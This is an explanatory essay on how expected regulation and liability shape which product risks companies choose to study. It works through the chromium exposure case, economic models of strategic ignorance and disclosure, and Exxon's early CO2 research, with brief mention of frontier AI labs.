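# How the threat of regulation shapes which risks companies choose to research

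## What firms decide when they study their own risks

The companies that make chemicals, drugs, fuels and software are often best placed to find out what harm their products do, and in most cases they decide for themselves how thoroughly to investigate. Expected laws and lawsuits influence that decision early. A firm that thinks a regulator may soon restrict its product has reason to want some studies and avoid others, because officials and judges may read the results. Lawyers, economists and public health researchers have studied these decisions mainly in older industries such as oil, tobacco and chemicals. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, now make the same kind of decision about their models.

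In the 1990s, American makers of chromium chemicals faced the threat of a stricter limit on workplace exposure. Hexavalent chromium, a form of the metal used in plating, alloys and pigments, causes lung cancer in workers who breathe it. Yet the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) allowed 52 micrograms per cubic metre of workplace air, a level a standards body had recommended in 1943 to prevent damage to the nose. In 1993 a trade union and the advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned OSHA to cut the limit to 0.25 micrograms. *Selected science* (Michaels, Monforton and Lurie, 2006) reconstructs the manufacturers' response from the industry's own documents. At a meeting in February 1996, consultants from the firm ChemRisk proposed obtaining and analysing the raw data from a cancer study, then unpublished, that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had funded, in order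 "to forestall" a new OSHA rule. The manufacturers also paid for their own study of workers at four plants with lower exposure. The researchers reported in September 2002 that these workers had died of lung cancer 66 percent more often than expected. In October 2004 OSHA publicly asked for data on low exposures, but the manufacturers did not send the report.

Lurie worked for the Public Citizen group that had sued the government for a stricter limit, so this is an opponent's account. But the key minutes and contracts were published alongside it.

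The manufacturers had to decide whether to study hazards at all, which ones to study, who would do the work and who would control it, and whether to publish the results. Every firm in their position makes these decisions, even if only by default.

Many firms choose not to study the risks of their products. *Commons Ignorance* (Wagner 2004), a law review article on missing environmental data, cites Johnson & Johnson, which received 150 complaints of the more serious kind about its tampons between 1975 and 1980. A California court found that by the time of the trial, the company had still not studied whether tampons were linked to vaginal infection. However, the lack of a study does not mean that a product is harmful. Merrell Dow did little safety testing of its drug Bendectin and lost early lawsuits over birth defects partly for that reason. Later research found that the drug caused such defects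 extremely rarely, if ever.

A firm that does test has to choose an effect, a population and a level of exposure, and these choices limit what the study can find. As Wagner points out, a clean result in a toxicity test shows only that the substance did not cause a few types of harm in one setting, such as cancer in rats that ate it. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021), a review of 68 works on how eight industries try to influence science, describes a mining company in Papua New Guinea that underestimated the damage from its mine by leaving certain variables unmeasured. The chromium makers' choice of low-exposure plants is harder to judge. It was convenient for them because low exposure ought to mean fewer cancers, but it was also good science, since most earlier studies covered older, dirtier plants and OSHA itself wanted the newer data.

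Control over the research can matter as much as its topic. The chromium makers paid ChemRisk and a second consulting firm, Exponent, through their trade association's lawyers in order to keep data and opinions confidential, according to the contract. They used an industry body, the Industrial Health Foundation, to hire the four-plant researchers, who came from a firm later called ENVIRON. A university scientist with an unrestricted right to publish would have been a riskier choice for the sponsors.

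Firms have many options between publishing a study in full and withholding it. The 2002 report combined data from all four plants because, as the researchers had argued in their proposal, each plant alone had too few workers to give a clear answer. Workers with intermediate exposure, from 1.2 to 5.8 micrograms, had about five times the odds of dying of lung cancer as those with the lowest exposure. OSHA was about to propose a limit of 1 microgram, so this group mattered most to the rule. In 2005 the researchers published the results for the two American plants separately, with three lung cancer deaths and no sign of elevated risk. OSHA received the German results that October, months after it had closed its record. In that version the researchers had merged the intermediate group with the lowest one, and elevated risk appeared only among the most exposed workers.

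The researchers replied that a journal had rejected the German paper and that the two countries measured exposure differently, in air and in urine. The numbers also leave some room for honest disagreement. With another set of German death rates, the overall excess in the pooled study falls from 66 to 37 percent, an excess that chance could explain. But the reply explains only why there were two separate papers, not the failure to send OSHA a finished report when the agency asked for such data.

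### Regulatory threat and the legal terms

A regulatory threat is a firm's expectation that a law, an agency rule or court-imposed liability may soon restrict its product or make it pay for harm. *Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026) instead defines it as any statement or action in which an official with power over a firm expresses or implies a wish for the firm to change its conduct. The paper reviews research on industries from broadcasting to Swedish textiles in which firms changed course before any rule was final. Most of that research concerns prices, emissions and voluntary codes, so it supports the claim that threats change firms' behavior but provides much less evidence on whether they change what firms study.

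The form of the threat affects which research is useful to the firm. When a legislature is considering a law, the firm needs research that will persuade politicians and the public. An agency writing a rule works under tighter constraints. OSHA's statute requires it to use the "best available evidence". A steel trade association warned that ignoring the two-plant chromium paper would be "arbitrary and capricious", a phrase that signals a legal challenge. A small study can therefore matter simply because it is in the agency's record. Under liability, courts usually order firms to pay for injuries after the harm has happened, and the research most likely to hurt the firm is in its own files.

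Courts apply two main standards of liability. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. The Congressional Research Service (2019), which advises the US Congress, describes the test as whether the defendant acted carefully or carelessly. Under strict liability, a firm pays however careful it was, but the injured person must still prove other parts of the case. In a suit over a defective product, these generally include that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*.

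Wagner argues that placing the burden of proof on plaintiffs rewards firms for knowing little about their risks, because a plaintiff often has no evidence of causation except what the firm has produced. The European Union's new product liability law, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, covers software as well as physical goods. According to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, the law eases the burden of proof but leaves it with the injured person.

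The burden is heaviest for latent harm, which appears long after exposure and is hard to trace to one product. Epidemiologists need at least twenty years of follow-up to begin to detect occupational cancers, and fewer than half of the workers in the American chromium paper had been followed that long. Time limits on lawsuits add to it. According to the European Parliament's summary, liability under the new EU law ends ten years after the product goes on the market, or 25 years if symptoms are slow to appear.

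Three further rules determine who gets to see a firm's research:

- Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's internal documents.
- Legal privilege exempts confidential communications between a client and its lawyers, along with material that lawyers prepare for litigation. This is why the chromium makers routed their consultants' contracts through attorneys.
- A duty to report obliges a firm to tell a regulator of evidence of harm once it has that evidence.

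US chemical makers have such a duty under the Toxic Substances Control Act. The four-plant study led to an EPA case about that duty, *In re Elementis Chromium, Inc* (2015). An administrative law judge imposed a $2,571,800 penalty on one manufacturer for not reporting the study, but the agency's appeals board reversed that decision.

Legal discovery and reporting duties apply only to information a firm already has. Wagner concludes that a manufacturer is better off not knowing its products' risks when no enforceable rule requires testing. Economists have also formally modeled this argument. Choosing not to learn something because the knowledge would bring duties, costs or liability is called strategic ignorance.

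### Four kinds of study

A firm threatened with regulation may pay for risk research, which investigates the harm a product may cause, and for other work such as critiques of outside studies. In the chromium case, firms paid for both the four-plant study and Exponent's critiques of the EPA-funded study. OSHA rejected most of those critiques. Risk research can inform the firm, or it can be defensive, meaning that it serves mainly to give the firm data and standing when officials debate a rule. A 1979 Exxon memo recommended research on carbon dioxide in nearly those terms. Defensive research can still produce sound findings. The chromium makers set out to defend themselves and ended up with some of the best evidence against the existing limit.

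Studies of other causes draw attention away from the product. Legg and colleagues call this "safe" research because the topic guarantees that the answer will not hurt the sponsor, even though the methods may be sound. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a count of projects sponsored by food companies, in which 40 percent looked at lack of physical activity as a risk factor and 10 percent looked at highly processed food. Research is diversionary when a firm picks the topic to draw attention away from its product. The term describes the choice of question, so a diversionary study of exercise may still be accurate.

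Firms also study substitutes and other fixes. A substitute can make a rule cheaper to obey. By 2006, the year OSHA's new limit on hexavalent chromium was due, *Shiny Science* was describing a new replacement for the chemical. Other fixes try to change customers' behaviour instead of the product. The alcohol industry, for example, has funded research on education programmes, which Legg and colleagues count as another form of "safe" research. A working substitute makes it harder for firms to argue that a ban would be ruinous, but a promising education programme can help them argue that no ban is needed.

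Finally, a firm can study what regulation would cost. These studies estimate lost jobs, higher prices or closed plants, and either take the hazard as given or ignore it. Legg and colleagues found that several industries had pressed governments to require business impact assessments, which give economic evidence more weight and make officials depend on figures that only the companies have.

### Evidence that a threat steered research

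When a firm studies its product under threat of regulation, the threat may not be the reason for the study. The most direct evidence of motive is a document in which someone at the firm states it, like the chromium minutes of 1996. Even these documents can overstate the role of regulation, because a consultant selling a research plan has reason to stress its usefulness against regulators, and a manager asking for a budget may do the same whatever the real interest in the work.

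Timing can help where no such document exists. If a threat drives research, the research should grow when the threat appears and shrink when it recedes. The decline is stronger evidence, because research budgets rise for many reasons. In the chromium case, the growth fits this pattern, with a petition in 1993 and consultants in 1996. But the threat lasted until the rule, so nobody can say whether the research would have stopped if the threat had receded earlier. Threats are also difficult to date. Álvarez Ugarte notes that officials often make their wishes known in private and informal contacts, which outsiders rarely see. Research that seems to come before a threat may therefore have followed one made privately.

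Researchers can compare a firm's research portfolio with that of funders who have no stake in the product. The food industry's figures of 40 and 10 percent are suggestive, but the comparison also needs the same count for projects that governments or charities paid for. For chromium, EPA-funded researchers studied more than 2,300 workers who had started at a Baltimore plant between 1950 and 1974, while the industry chose cleaner, more modern plants. The difference is real but hard to interpret, because each choice left a gap that the other could fill.

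Several ordinary explanations, most obviously cost, predict some of the same behaviour. Wagner cites an estimate of $231 million for testing a single drug in the early 1990s, and adds that long-term safety studies are often inconclusive and that competitors can use any favourable results for free. A firm with no fear of regulators might skip a study for these reasons alone. But if budgets are the cause, hazard research should rise and fall with the rest of the firm's research spending.

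Scientific fashion may also explain which risks a firm studies, since company scientists read the same journals as everyone else. If so, the firm's topics should change along with those of independent funders. Researchers disagree about how much industry money draws academic work away from these shared topics. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites studies on both sides, and notes that surveys provide weak evidence on this question because scientists may not notice what influences their choices.

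People inside firms may also be sincerely worried about a hazard. *The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis*, a guide for reviewers that is generally wary of company funding, accepts that industry-funded reviews can answer legitimate and useful questions. Sincere concern should outlast the threat of regulation and lead firms to release bad results as well as good ones. The chromium makers do poorly by that measure, whatever their reasons for starting the study. Motives can also combine. For example, a worried scientist may get a budget only because the legal department expects a rule.

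The hardest problem is that outsiders mostly see the internal papers of firms that have been sued. *The 'snowball effect'* reports that American lawsuits in the 1990s made over 70 million pages of tobacco papers public, and *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* states that outsiders can examine how the industry's research worked only because of such releases. Legg and colleagues built on an earlier comparison of five industries, whose documents also came mostly from litigation. The chromium papers became available in a rarer way, after the Industrial Health Foundation went bankrupt and Michaels and colleagues found a notice of the hearing online.

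Firms that attract lawsuits are probably not typical. Their products are more likely to have hurt people, and plaintiffs' lawyers look for the most damaging pages in their files. A company may never have had to open its files if it studied a hazard, found it and quietly changed the product, or if it was careful to put nothing in writing. The known cases may therefore overstate or understate how common the behaviour is, and they can't be used to estimate it. This bias also distorts comparisons between industries. Legg and colleagues found tobacco companies using all 19 of the strategies in their typology and gambling companies using 10, but they caution that a blank in their table means only that they found no evidence, and researchers have been able to read the tobacco industry's files more fully than any other industry's.

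## Why a firm may prefer not to know about a hazard

Company files give only a partial view of motives, so economists have turned to theoretical models. They specify a rule, calculate what a profit-seeking firm would earn with and without knowledge of a hazard, and see which it would choose. The argument rests mostly on four such models, published between 1992 and 2026. They show which rules would make ignorance profitable, but not how often real firms act that way.

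In a hypothetical example, a company sells a product that earns 100. The product has a 0.3 probability of being harmful, and nobody yet knows whether it is. If it is harmful, it causes damage of 80, which the company must pay if proved responsible. A conclusive test costs 2, and the company must disclose the result. If the test finds harm, a redesign that removes it costs 50.

### When the firm always pays for the harm

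Suppose first that every harmful product leads to a successful claim. A company that skips the test expects to pay 0.3 × 80 = 24 in claims. Redesigning the product without testing would cost 50, so it leaves the product as it is. A company that tests pays 2 for the test and has a 0.3 chance of paying 50 for a redesign, so it expects to pay 2 + 0.3 × 50 = 17. Testing therefore saves the company 7 on average. Society gains the same amount, because the company's payments to victims equal their losses.

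Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, established the general result for strict liability. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, summarise it: firms acquire the socially best amount of information and take the best level of care. The reasoning is easiest to see in the standard accident model that they build on. Accidents become less likely as a firm spends more on care, but the firm doesn't know whether an accident would do small or large damage. An ignorant firm sets its care for the average, which is too much if the activity is safe and too little if it is dangerous. Knowledge lets the firm match its care to the damage, and a firm that pays for all the damage keeps the whole saving. (Bajtelsmit and Thistle go on to show that liability insurance can undo this incentive.)

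Under negligence, whether the company tests depends on what courts count as care. If they judge it only by what it knew, an untested product costs it nothing, because it had no reason to spend 50 to avoid an expected loss of 24. Testing still costs 17, so the company stays ignorant. If courts instead treat the failure to test as careless, the untested product costs 24 again and the company tests. Shavell compared several negligence rules, including some that based liability on the decision to learn as well as the level of care, and concluded that whether firms learn the right amount depends on the details of the rule. Courts have sometimes punished ignorance, as in the early Bendectin cases.

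### Penalties that need proof

The result for strict liability holds only if the firm pays each time it causes harm. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* gives two reasons why it may not: nobody may sue, and the firm may be unable to pay in full.

Suppose outsiders can prove the harm without the company's help only one time in ten. Skipping the test now has an expected cost of 0.3 × 0.1 × 80 = 2.4. Testing still costs 17, because the company must disclose a bad result even if outsiders could not have proved the harm, so the company doesn't test.

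The company would refuse the test even if it were free. Testing would still lead to expected redesign costs of 15, compared with 2.4 for staying ignorant, so the company would pay up to 12.6 to avoid learning the answer. This is strategic ignorance in the strict sense, and the example puts numbers on Wagner's legal argument that manufacturers gain by not knowing.

Raising the fine doesn't solve the problem. For the test to pay, the fine would have to exceed 17 ÷ 0.03, or about 567, which is more than five times what the product earns. If the product is the company's only asset, the company can't pay more than 100, so its expected loss from staying ignorant is at most 3. Better detection would work in principle, but with the fine left at 80, outsiders would have to prove the harm about 71 percent of the time. To do that, a regulator would need research almost as good as the company's own test.

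### What a duty to disclose does to the value of a test

Much of the company's reluctance comes from the duty to disclose. If it could keep a bad result secret, it would stay quiet, because a one-in-ten chance of a fine of 80 costs less on average than a redesign at 50. A secret test would then cost only 2 more than no test, compared with 14.6 more for a disclosed one, so even a modest benefit from a clean result would justify testing in secret.

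Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, studied this effect on its own, in a market where firms pay nothing for harm and only buyers react. Each firm makes a different product and can pay to learn how harmful it is. Buyers know how harm is distributed across products, but not how harmful a particular product is or whether its maker has checked.

As a made-up example of the model, suppose a firm faces a straight-line demand curve and earns a profit of (10 − h)² ÷ 4, where h is the harm that buyers expect from its product. The true harm is 0 or 4 with equal probability. If every firm must disclose what it learns, buyers expect a harm of 2 from a firm that doesn't check, and that firm earns 16. A firm that checks earns either 25 or 9, for an average of 17. Knowledge is therefore worth 1, because the firm can set its price to suit the product.

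If firms can stay silent about what they find, they publish good news and withhold bad news. If two thirds of firms check, half of the products from silent firms are unchecked and half are known to be bad, so buyers expect harm of 3 from any of them. A silent firm earns 12.25. A firm that checks earns 25 if the news is good and 12.25 if it is bad, an average of about 18.6, so knowledge is worth about 6.4. This is more than when firms cannot stay silent, because firms can now hide bad news and buyers are more suspicious of those that report nothing.

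The model depends on some firms really being ignorant. In earlier work by the economist Sanford Grossman, buyers knew that every seller knew the quality of its own goods. The best sellers in any silent group would therefore speak up to distinguish themselves, until only the worst stayed silent. Polinsky and Shavell assume instead that some firms never looked, and buyers in their model can't tell those firms from ones that are withholding bad news. They also assume that an ignorant firm can't prove its ignorance to buyers, although the state can find out what a firm knows by requiring testimony under oath.

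The chromium makers' handling of their four-plant study looks much like the voluntary case. If they had expected to hand over the results whatever they showed, they might never have started the study. However, they may have thought the law already required them to report it, and the model does not account for firms that disobey.

Forced disclosure lowers the value of knowledge in this model but never makes it negative, so firms that can learn cheaply still do. A firm would turn down free information only if the finding could bring something worse than lower sales, such as the fine or the redesign in the example. Polinsky and Shavell find that the same conclusions hold under negligence, because courts in the model set the right standard of care and firms meet it. Under strict liability, buyers know they will receive compensation and don't care about the risk, so the disclosure rule doesn't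 affect what firms learn.

Economists disagree about whether the lost research is a reason to let firms keep quiet. Polinsky and Shavell show that either forced or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Forced disclosure gives buyers everything firms know, but under voluntary disclosure firms know more and publish more good news. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, had concluded that freedom to keep quiet leads to too much information-gathering, some of it useless to society, and that sellers should have to disclose.

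Sengupta (2017), in *Information Acquisition and Disclosure of Environmental Risk*, finds that a duty to disclose makes firms more willing to research their risks, the opposite of Polinsky and Shavell's result. In the model, two firms sell the same good and owe compensation for any environmental damage that comes to light. Each can pay to learn how likely its own process is to cause damage. The duty encourages this research because each firm's risk is in effect part of its costs, and firms that compete on quantity gain when they know each other's costs. It also leads them to produce more, which raises expected damage. The two results are compatible because Sengupta compares mandatory disclosure with no disclosure, whereas Polinsky and Shavell compare it with voluntary disclosure, which lets firms publish only good news. Polinsky and Shavell's comparison is closer to the choice most companies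 have.

### Publishing just enough to avoid a rule

These models assume the rule is already in place, whereas *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) examines how firms behave when a regulator is only threatening to act. Two firms compete for an investor's money. Before knowing its results, each firm commits to how accurate its reports will be, from useless to fully revealing. Without regulation, the firms may disclose little, because their managers dislike the swings in investment that informative reports cause. The regulator can force full disclosure, but enforcement is costly, so the threat is believable only if the gain to investors would exceed the cost of enforcement.

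The firms can avert the rule by voluntarily disclosing enough that its remaining benefit would not exceed its cost. If full disclosure would be worth 10 to investors and enforcing it would cost 6, the firms need to volunteer reports worth 4. Suijs and Wielhouwer find that voluntary disclosure mostly stops at this point. When enforcement is cheap, firms have to volunteer more, and often the only stable arrangement is for one of the two firms to publish much more than the other, which benefits from the missing rule without doing its share. Each firm would prefer to be the one that publishes less, so the attempt may collapse and bring on the rule.

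The cited examples of how companies respond to the threat of regulation are mixed. American companies improved their reporting of environmental liabilities in the early 1990s, when the Securities and Exchange Commission was threatening to act, but not by enough, and further rules followed in 1996. A former head of the commission gave hedge funds a similar warning in 2007, and they failed to prevent the laws that followed the financial crisis.

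Applied to hazards, the model predicts that firms will publish more about their risks as the threat of a rule grows, but only about enough to satisfy the regulator, and that some will leave the work to others. If the threat recedes, the extra disclosure should shrink. This application is a stretch, though, because the firms in the model report on investment returns, pay nothing for accuracy, and face a rule about reporting. A chemical company that publishes an honest toxicity study may bring on a ban, which is a much larger loss than volatile investment. The prediction is therefore more reliable for policies on testing and routine reports than for a finding that could end a product.

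### Rules that apply when nobody has proof

A regulator can also act against a product because its effects are unknown. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) includes this possibility in its model of a firm developing a new product. The firm divides its resources between development and looking for harm. Putting more into the search makes the product less likely to succeed, and anything the firm finds becomes public. The regulator can act only after launch. If somebody has proved the harm, the regulator can ban the product, or allow it and impose a fine no larger than the firm's profit. If the harm is unknown, the regulator can investigate within a budget or try to ban the product as a precaution. Courts and politics may block such a ban, so it succeeds only with probability φ (phi).

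The firm looks for harm if having the harm known would raise its earnings enough to make up for the lower chance of a successful product. When the regulator can only impose fines, the firm usually earns more if the harm stays unknown.

The company in the example keeps 97.6 on average after expected fines if it doesn't test its product, and 83 if it does. If the regulator bans untested products with probability φ, the untested product is worth 97.6 × (1 − φ), which falls below 83 once φ passes about 15 percent. A fairly small risk of a ban therefore makes testing the better choice, which no fine the company could afford would do, because under a ban the company loses its earnings whether or not anyone can show that the product is harmful.

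The difference between fines and bans is greatest for harm that victims can't trace. If outsiders can prove the harm only one time in a hundred, the fine needed to make the company test rises from about 567 to about 5,670, but the risk of a ban needed to do the same rises only from 15 to 17 percent. The costs in the table include lost earnings.

| Rule | Cost of not testing | Cost of testing | Company's choice |
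|---|---|---|---|
| Company always pays 80 for harm | 24 | 17 | Test |
| Fine of 80, proof 10% of the time | 2.4 | 17 | Don't test |
| Fine of 80, proof 1% of the time | 0.24 | 17 | Don't test |
| Same fine, proof 10% of the time, 25% ban risk if untested | 26.8 | 17 | Test |
| Same fine, proof 1% of the time, 25% ban risk if untested | 25.2 | 17 | Test |

Large fines can even discourage testing when a company can't redesign its product, because a bad result then means paying the fine. Figueroa and colleagues mainly have in mind products that are hard to change, such as asbestos or lead paint. If the company in the example can't redesign its product, it will test only when the risk of a ban exceeds about 7 percent with a fine of 20, 24 percent with a fine of 80, and 30 percent with a fine of 100.

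They conclude that the firm doesn't look for harm at all if the rules get the regulator to make the best decisions for society. When the expected harm is smaller than the product's total value to the firm and its customers, the best decision is to leave an untested product on the market, so the firm gains nothing by finding harm. When the expected harm is larger, the regulator should ban the untested product, which gives the firm a reason to look. But a regulator that cares only about consumers won't investigate enough unless it can collect the maximum fine, and that fine takes away everything the firm could gain from finding harm.

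Lawmakers who want the firm to do research therefore have to accept worse decisions elsewhere. They must allow bans without proof, hold down fines and often limit the regulator's own research budget. In one set of simulations, the product is worth 1 to the firm and 1 to consumers. When expected harm is 1.49, it would be best for society if the firm spent 40 percent of its resources looking for harm, but the best workable rules lead it to spend nothing. When expected harm is 1.65, the best workable rules lead it to spend 38 percent.

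The regulator must also be willing to use its power. In the model, it will ban an untested product only if the expected harm exceeds what consumers gain from it. The expected harm in the example is 24, so if customers value the product at more than that, the regulator will not ban it. Figueroa and colleagues find that in such cases no combination of fines, budgets and ban powers gets the firm to research the hazard. Their model therefore predicts little voluntary risk research on popular products whose dangers seem moderate, even under a strict law.

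Banning products without proof of harm can lead companies to test too much. If the law treats every untested product alike, a company whose product has only a 1 percent chance of being harmful will test it once the chance of a ban exceeds about 2.4 percent, even though the test costs more than the harm it could be expected to prevent. An evidence-before-sale rule is the extreme case, since it keeps a product off the market until its maker supplies safety data. Figueroa and colleagues find that firms do too much risk research under the equivalent of such a rule. They also note that regulators may have banned some products without good reason, including cyclamate sweeteners in the United States, but they cite thalidomide and CFCs as cases where precaution prevented serious harm.

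### Competition

When two firms compete for the same market, each has more to lose by putting resources into risk research than a monopolist would. Figueroa and colleagues model a contest in which the winner takes the whole market, and a firm's chance of winning depends partly on how much it puts into development and partly on luck. Each firm looks for harm less than a monopolist would. But since either firm's finding becomes public, the two firms together may be more likely to find the harm than a monopolist.

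In the paper's numerical example, two competing firms are more likely than a monopolist to find a harm only when luck matters a great deal in the contest between them. The monopolist puts 47.5 percent of its resources into looking for harm, which gives it a 47.5 percent chance of finding it. When luck plays little part, the two competing firms put in nothing. With more luck, each puts in 18 percent, and the chance that at least one of them finds the harm is 33 percent. When luck matters a great deal, each puts in about 29 percent, and their combined chance rises to just under 50 percent.

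The combined figure assumes that one firm's research shows whether both firms' products are hazardous. This is reasonable for two makers of the same chemical. If each product has its own hazards, a firm learns little about them from a rival's study, and the only remaining effect of competition is that each firm does less research. The prediction that competition reduces each firm's research is therefore more secure than the prediction that it may raise the total.

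### A hazard that the rule does not name

These models have a single hazard, while real products have many, and rules usually cover only some of them. Suppose the product in the example has a second possible hazard. It is as likely as the first, costs the same to test for and fix, and carries the same fine of 80 if outsiders prove it, which they again do one time in ten. The regulator bans a product with probability 0.25 if its maker hasn't tested for the first hazard, but has no rule about the second.

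The company expects to keep 71.4 if it runs no tests, 80.6 if it tests only for the first hazard, about 60 if it tests only for the second, and 66 if it tests for both. So it studies the hazard that the rule names and ignores the other. It would make the same choice if the second hazard did ten times as much damage as the first, as long as the fine and the chance of proof stayed the same, because it counts only what it pays.

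The rule also affects how the company designs the test. Suppose it can choose between a narrow test that detects only the first hazard and a broad test that detects both, at the same price. If the second hazard is present, detecting it means spending 50 on a redesign instead of facing an expected fine of 8. The second hazard is present three times in ten, so the broad test costs the company 12.6 more on average, and the company chooses the narrow one. An outsider would then see a firm doing more safety research than before, all of it competent, and might not notice that the test could not detect the second hazard.

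Real testing rules are often this specific. Polinsky and Shavell point out that American law requires bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not to test them with a heavier rider or to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame of a set strength for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is toxic. Manufacturers may still have studied the questions these rules leave out.

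A company has less reason to favour research on a hazard named in a rule over one that isn't if outsiders are likely to find the unnamed hazard, if the company expects the next rule to cover it, or if the law requires evidence that the whole product is safe. But under such a general requirement, someone must still decide which tests are enough, and in practice this often means testing for a list of named hazards.

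### Cheap fixes, reputation and staff

Whether a company tests for a hazard depends as much on the cost of the fix as on the rule. Facing only a fine of 80 and a one-in-ten chance of proof, the company in the example would test if the redesign cost less than about 1.3. This suggests that, without any risk of a ban, firms will study hazards they expect to be cheap to fix and avoid those that would probably require withdrawing the product. The model by Figueroa and colleagues mostly leaves out hazards that are cheap to fix, so it probably understates how much research firms do on products that are easy to change.

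Concern for its reputation can lead a company to test a product even without a rule. If customers would pay less for an untested product, a fall in earnings of about 15 is enough to make the company test, about the same effect as a 15 percent risk of a ban. The loss from a scandal would have to be much larger, because outsiders are so unlikely to discover the harm. The company would need to lose about 487 on top of the fine, which is possible only if it has other products or a valuable brand to protect. Large, well-known companies should therefore study their hazards more than small ones, if victims can trace the harm. If they can't, there will rarely be a scandal, and customers may not know that a product is untested.

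The four main models treat the firm as a single decision-maker and leave out its staff. Lee, in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, adds a possible whistle-blower to a model of a seller under strict liability. In this model, the seller may secretly test too much, so that it can drop or repair a harmful product before the public notices, or test too little, for fear that an employee will leak a bad result.

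In the example, a company that has secretly found harm will stay quiet as long as the chance of exposure is below 62.5 percent, the point at which the expected fine equals the cost of the redesign. If it trusts its staff to keep the secret, it can run a test without having to act on the result. But if it expects a leak, a secret test is little different from one it must disclose, and it has the same reason to avoid testing. Protection for whistle-blowers may therefore reveal more of what firms already know while making them less willing to pay for new studies.

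Staff can also want the answer for its own sake. Scientists may take a job because it lets them study a hazard, and leave if the company stops them. If replacing them would cost more than 14.6, the company in the example is better off letting them run the test. Some can begin a study with data the company already has, without asking for a budget. Management then has to decide whether to stop the work, and a court may later find an order to stop in the company's files.

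## Oil, CFCs and research done to be ready for a law

In the late 1970s, scientists at the American oil company Exxon asked to study whether carbon dioxide (CO2) from burning fuel was warming the planet, and management paid for the work. Under Figueroa and colleagues' model, Exxon had little reason to agree, because the hazard came from its main products, no redesign would remove it cheaply, and nobody could trace the harm to one company. Exxon's papers list several reasons for going ahead, including the prospect of government policy on CO2.

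Exxon (1978) set out the programme in a letter of 7 December to Edward David, the president of its research arm. US government stations had measured a steady rise in atmospheric CO2 since 1957. Scientists disagreed about how much of the rise came from fuel and how much from cleared forests, and they did not know how fast the oceans absorbed the gas.

The letter proposed three projects. A tanker sailing between the Persian Gulf, Aruba and Houston would measure CO2 in the air and the surface water. Drilling ships off Australia would use radon, a natural radioactive gas, to find out how weather affects how fast gas passes between air and sea. A laboratory would analyse about 100 bottles of old wine, probably from a single French château. Fossil fuel is so old that its radioactive carbon has decayed, so grapes that grew in air with more CO2 from fuel contain less radioactive carbon.

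The two projects at sea were parts of one calculation:

CO2 flow into the sea = transfer coefficient × difference in CO2 pressure between air and water

Exxon would get the pressure difference from the tanker and the coefficient from the drilling ships. It expected the first phase to cost $0.5 million and the whole programme, up to 1984, $8 million. It hoped the US Department of Energy would pay for the tanker work in the second phase.

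Exxon wanted to know what the greenhouse effect might do to its business. It also wanted its own scientists to judge other people's findings and "carry bad news, if any" to the corporation, and it thought the work would be good for its image. The letter does not mention legislation. But six days later, the research arm's management council received another argument for the programme: giving the government good information would "reduce the business risk of poorly formulated Government policy" (Long, 1981, *Atmospheric CO2 Scoping Study*).

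Garvey (2019), in *Written Statement to the Congressional Oversight Committee*, remembered the purpose similarly. Exxon had hired Edward Garvey in July 1978 to help Henry Shaw, the scientist who led the project. Shaw and possibly others told him that the research would earn Exxon a "place at the table" when scientists and policy makers discussed climate change and what to do about it. Garvey was recounting what he had been told forty years earlier, but he and his colleagues made the same point about the business risk of inadequate policy in slides they showed to a federal agency in March 1979.

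To be taken seriously, Exxon had to accept terms that the chromium makers avoided. It worked with Wallace Broecker and Taro Takahashi, two well-known geochemists at Columbia University, who insisted on sharing the findings freely and publishing without restrictions. Exxon fitted out the Esso Atlantic, then the fourth-largest ship in the world, and built a new instrument that could survive on board. It also sent professional photographers to film the work for its shareholders. The government declined to contribute, so Exxon paid the full cost, which peaked at more than $900,000 a year.

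Some answers to these questions would have helped Exxon, but it did not know the answers in advance. If the oceans absorbed CO2 quickly, the planet would warm more slowly, and if cleared forests accounted for much of the rise in CO2, fuel was less to blame. Both questions were also priorities in the federal CO2 programme, which spent $14 million in 1980, and Long wrote that Exxon had chosen its projects partly for that reason. A company that wants to be included in the discussion has to study the same topics as the other participants, so comparing Exxon's topics with those of independent funders reveals little about its motives in this case.

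### Shaw's memo of November 1979

Exxon had already committed to the greenhouse study when Shaw sent a memo, *Research in Atmospheric Science*, asking Harold Weinberg, a senior research manager, for much broader research. Climate Files' *1979 Exxon Memo on Atmospheric Science Research to Influence Legislation* dates the memo to 19 November 1979.

Shaw listed eight topics. Four concerned familiar air pollution problems: how sulphates and nitrates travel across continents and oceans, how acid rain forms, how fine particles form and spread, and how carcinogens and metals stick to those particles. The others were human influence on climate, damage to the ozone layer from hydrocarbons and other compounds, loss of oxygen in the oceans, and, last on the list, the greenhouse effect. The topics belonged to disciplines that, as Shaw noted, rarely interacted at Exxon. They were connected mainly by the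 possibility that governments would restrict fuels because of them.

Shaw drew warnings from two other industries. A decade earlier, scientists had said that exhaust from a planned fleet of supersonic aircraft would damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. By 1979, Shaw wrote, the scientific community thought the alarm had been mistaken, and better-prepared aircraft makers could have presented data to show it. The second warning concerned Freon, DuPont's brand of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators. Shaw accepted that the damage to ozone was probably real in this case, but thought that if the chemical industry had seen the problem coming, it could have worked on substitute propellants, stopped using Freon voluntarily and perhaps avoided government intervention.

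The aircraft makers needed research that could rebut a false alarm, and the Freon makers needed early warning of a real hazard and time to replace the product. A company can't know beforehand which position it is in, but Shaw's programme would have been useful to Exxon in either.

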